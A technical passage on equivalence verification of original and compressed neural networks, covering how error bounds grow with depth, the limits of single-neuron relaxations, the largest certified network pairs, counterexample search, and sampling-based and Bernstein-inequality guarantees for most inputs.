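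In practice, the numbers are far smaller than these. The output set that Tran and colleagues computed for one ACAS Xu requirement had only 421 stars, partly because the input region was limited. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives a more general explanation. It proves that the average number of regions at the start of training is far below the maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. In the paper's experiments, the number also stayed small throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped.

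If $g$ is a slightly changed copy of $f$, many of its planes lie close to planes of $f$. In the example, the second neurons switch at 0.5 and 5/9, leaving a narrow piece between them. Such slivers add to the work and can make linear programming solvers unreliable. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* reports that, during development of the tool NNEquiv, a solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on the queries it had received earlier. NNEquiv therefore discards a piece only after a solver using exact fractions confirms that it is empty.

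### Splitting only where it is needed

A verifier can skip individual pieces when a loose bound is enough to decide a larger part of the region. NNEquiv's exact version took 54,390 seconds on nine pairs of networks. A version that started with zonotopes and split neurons only when the proof failed took 2,489 seconds, and further improvements reduced this to 1,553.

A zonotope that is too large also makes some neurons look unstable when they aren't, and a verifier may waste time splitting on them ("ghost splits"). Only the first neuron that looks unstable on a branch is certain to be unstable, because no earlier approximation has affected it.

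Predicting how much splitting a branch needs is difficult. NNEquiv took 19,191 seconds with a rule that split every branch as deeply as the deepest one so far. It took 635 seconds in a simulation that was given the right depth in advance. Better prediction could save up to 60% of the best practical time.

Verifiers of single networks face the same problem. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the search trees that $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN builds as it splits. For five image classifiers, they report tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems. At least 96.6% of the splits kept or improved the bound. Ren and colleagues used this regularity to skip several levels of splitting at once, which reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

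### How an error grows from layer to layer

A short calculation shows why depth loosens bounds. Applying differential verification's rule for one connection to a whole layer, and taking norms, gives

$$e_k = \lVert W \rVert\, e_{k-1} + \lVert \Delta W \rVert\, r_{k-1}.$$

Here $e_k$ bounds the difference after layer $k$, $W$ contains the weights of $f$, $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, and $r_{k-1}$ bounds the activations of $g$ entering the layer. For the infinity norm, $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. The ReLU doesn't appear because it never increases a difference.

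For the example pair, the first layer gives $e_1 = 0.1$. The output weights are 1 and −1 in both networks, so $e_2 = 2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. This bound is the same as the one from difference intervals and is twice the true discrepancy.

Now take two networks with six layers, weight norms of at most 3, a weight change of 0.01 per layer, no biases, and inputs between −1 and 1:

| After layer | Bound on activations | Bound on the difference |
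|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 729 | 14.58 |

In this case $e_k = 0.01 \times k \times 3^{k-1}$. Most of the growth comes from the factor of 3 per layer, which also multiplies the activations. The bound on the difference rises only from 0.33% of the activation bound after one layer to 2% after six. With weight norms of 1, the bound on the difference after six layers would be 0.06.

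The recursion is nearly tight for some networks. If each layer has a single neuron with a weight of 3 in $f$ and 2.99 in $g$, the outputs at $x = 1$ are 729 and about 714.54. They differ by 14.46, which is almost the whole bound. Real layers mix positive and negative weights, so many contributions cancel, but a calculation with norms assumes they all add up. Zonotopes and linear bounds preserve some of this cancellation.

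### Unstable neurons, wide regions and heavy pruning

A stable neuron adds no error of its own. For an unstable neuron with input between $l$ and $u$, the zonotope's strip has height $-ul/(u - l)$. Later layers multiply this error by their weights. Widening the input region makes the strips taller and makes more neurons unstable.

Suppose a neuron's input is centred at 1. If it can vary by up to 1 in either direction, the neuron is stable and the error is zero. If it can vary by 2, its range is [−1, 3] and the strip is 0.75 high; if it can vary by 4, the height is 1.875. The error therefore grows faster than the region. Over several layers, this can lead to the growth seen in quantized ACAS Xu networks, where average widths rose from 1.4 to more than 700.

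Splitting the input region can tighten the bounds again, but the number of subregions grows quickly. ReluDiff examined about a thousandth as many subregions as ReluVal because its bounds were tighter.

Pruning increases the true difference as well as the looseness. If we delete the second neuron of $f$ instead of rounding its weights, the discrepancy rises from 0.1 to 1.4, the neuron's largest output, so no valid bound can be smaller than 1.4. Any error in the bounds on a deleted neuron also carries over in full to the bound on the difference, whereas only a small fraction would carry over if the weights had changed slightly.

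Retraining after pruning usually changes the remaining weights too. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* tests ReluDiff on two retrained ACAS Xu networks. Their weights changed by about 0.48 on average, compared with 0.00009 for shortened weights. ReluDiff couldn't prove a tolerance of 0.05 for either network, but NNEquiv, which doesn't match neurons, proved it in 167 seconds for one and 327 seconds for the other.

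### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

Many verifiers enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape. The tightest such shape is the triangle that constrained zonotopes use. Better slopes or multipliers can't remove any point of this triangle, because any convex shape that contains the whole ReLU graph must also contain the triangle.

This sets a limit, which we can calculate for the example by comparing $f$ with an identical copy of itself at $x = 0$. In each copy, the first neuron receives 0, and its triangle allows any output from 0 to 1.05. The second receives 0.5, and its triangle allows any output from 0.5 to 0.7. If the two copies' outputs can vary independently, the difference can reach 1.05 + 0.2 = 1.25. No method that encloses the neurons one at a time can prove a smaller bound on the whole region, even though the true difference is zero. For $f$ and $g$, the limit is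 1.3.

Splitting the region and differential verification both avoid this limit. Differential verification encloses matching neurons together, which rules out an output of 1.05 in one copy and 0 in the other.

The limit applies to a single pass of one family of methods, but the hardness result for approximation applies to every polynomial-time method, including differential verification.

### The largest certified pairs

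The size of a network alone says little about how hard it is to certify, because the proof may cover a large region or only a few changing pixels. These are among the largest pairs with a proven bound:

| Original network | What can vary | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier, 5 layers of 2,048, with 1% pruned | 30 pixels, by up to 0.46 | 0.015 |
| The same classifier, with 15% pruned | 30 pixels, by up to 0.37 | 0.12 |
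| VGG16 photo classifier, 7.9 million parameters | One corner of one picture, by up to 0.05 | About 31 for one score |
| Digit classifier, 4 layers of 1,024, with 16-bit weights | Every pixel, by 3 of 255 grey levels | 1 for one score, on 22 of 100 images |
| Lorenz system, 5 layers of 1,024 | The system's three state variables | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues computed the worst-case results in the first two rows with NeuroDiff's method. The classifier has about 23 million weights, but the proof lets only 30 pixels vary. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so those 30 can change a great deal. Li and colleagues don't state the range of the scores, so a bound of 0.015 is hard to judge.

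The two rows also show the effect of pruning. With 15% pruned, the certified radius was smaller even though the tolerance was eight times as large.

Methods exist for convolutional networks, but VGG16's difference of 31 in a score that was originally 16 is weak evidence of equivalence. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the basic tools are incomplete. Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work, and NNV 3.0 can't yet analyze attention.

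### Measuring looseness by searching for bad inputs

A large bound can mean that the networks really differ or that the analysis is loose. The true discrepancy is at least the largest difference found on any tested input and at most the proven bound, so the bound can overestimate it by no more than the gap between those two values.

Random inputs are a reasonable start, and following the slope of the difference can improve them. In the example pair, a search that starts at $x = 0.7$ moves right to $x = 1$ and finds a difference of 0.1. A search that starts at $x = 0.3$ gets stuck because the difference is zero everywhere nearby, so several starting points are needed. Since the largest difference is at least 0.1, the merged zonotope's bound of 1.411 may be about 14 times too high, but its bound of 0.144 after cuts at 0 and 0.5 is at most 44% too high.

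In the NNEquiv experiments, the tool proved that the scores of one ACAS Xu network and its smaller student differ by less than 0.05 on an input region, and the researchers found a difference of at least 0.005 there. The largest difference is therefore known to within a factor of ten. Lowering the upper bound takes longer, because proofs generally become slower as the tolerance shrinks.

A search of this kind would also have helped explain why the transfer rule failed on six safe networks in Xiang and Shao's ACAS Xu test. If it had found differences close to the bounds, that would have shown that the compressed networks differed from their originals by nearly that much. Finding only small differences wouldn't have proved that the analysis was loose, because a search can miss the worst input.

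Some pairs remain undecided even after both approaches. In tests by Teuber and colleagues, VeryDiff left 287 of the 701 digit problems (41%) undecided, but only three of the 306 ACAS Xu problems.

NNEquiv found counterexamples for 890 of 900 regions within two minutes each, while a mixed-integer solver found 305. But every region was centred on an input already known to be a counterexample, so running the two networks on the 900 centres would have solved every problem. The result is therefore little evidence of how well either tool finds rare failures.

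### Guarantees for most inputs

If a worst-case proof is infeasible, we can try to show that the difference stays within epsilon on nearly all inputs. The simplest method is random sampling. Suppose we draw 46,050 inputs independently and find no difference above epsilon. If the difference exceeded epsilon on more than 0.01% of inputs, the chance of finding no such input in the sample would be below 1%, so we can say with 99% confidence that it exceeds epsilon on at most 0.01% of inputs.

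The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. The method also doesn't need access to the weights, so it works for any pair of networks that one can run, including convolutional networks and transformers.

The method of Li and colleagues involves no sampling. Starting from linear bounds on the output difference, they need to limit the probability that such a linear function of a random input strays far from its average. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of the values. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's, which also considers the variance $\sigma^2$. By this inequality, the function exceeds its average by $t$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-q}$, where

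$$q = \frac{3t^2}{6\sigma^2 + 2Mt}$$

and $M$ is the function's largest possible distance from its average. Compression usually causes errors that vary little, so including the variance should help.

In their small example, $x$ is uniform on [−1, 1], and the difference lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 on at least 13.9% of the inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. With only one input, we can calculate the fraction directly from the two lines. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line is above −0.5 for every $x$ greater than −5/9, so the difference stays within 0.5 on at least 7/9 of the inputs, or 78%. Most of the looseness in this example therefore comes from the probability inequalities, but an exact calculation is harder with many inputs.

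On the pruned photo classifier, allowing exceptions on 0.01% of the region increased the certified radius by 9% to 20% over the worst-case result. Li and colleagues' discussion gives 15.7% as the minimum gain, but their table shows 8.7% for the lightest pruning. The 8.7% figure may be an underestimate, because the new radius of 0.499966 suggests that the search stopped at a limit of 0.5.

This method also gets looser as networks get deeper, because it depends on the same linear bounds as a worst-case proof. For digit classifiers with layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius certified for 99.99% of the inputs fell from 0.032 with three layers to 0.017 with four. Random sampling avoids this problem, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

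Both methods can miss a concentrated failure. Suppose a compressed ACAS Xu network is badly wrong in a corner of its input region spanning 5% of the range of each of the five inputs. That corner makes up $0.05^5$, or about 0.00003%, of the region. The chance that any of the 46,050 samples hit it would be 1.4%. A guarantee for 99.99% of the inputs would be true even if every input in the corner produced the wrong advisory.
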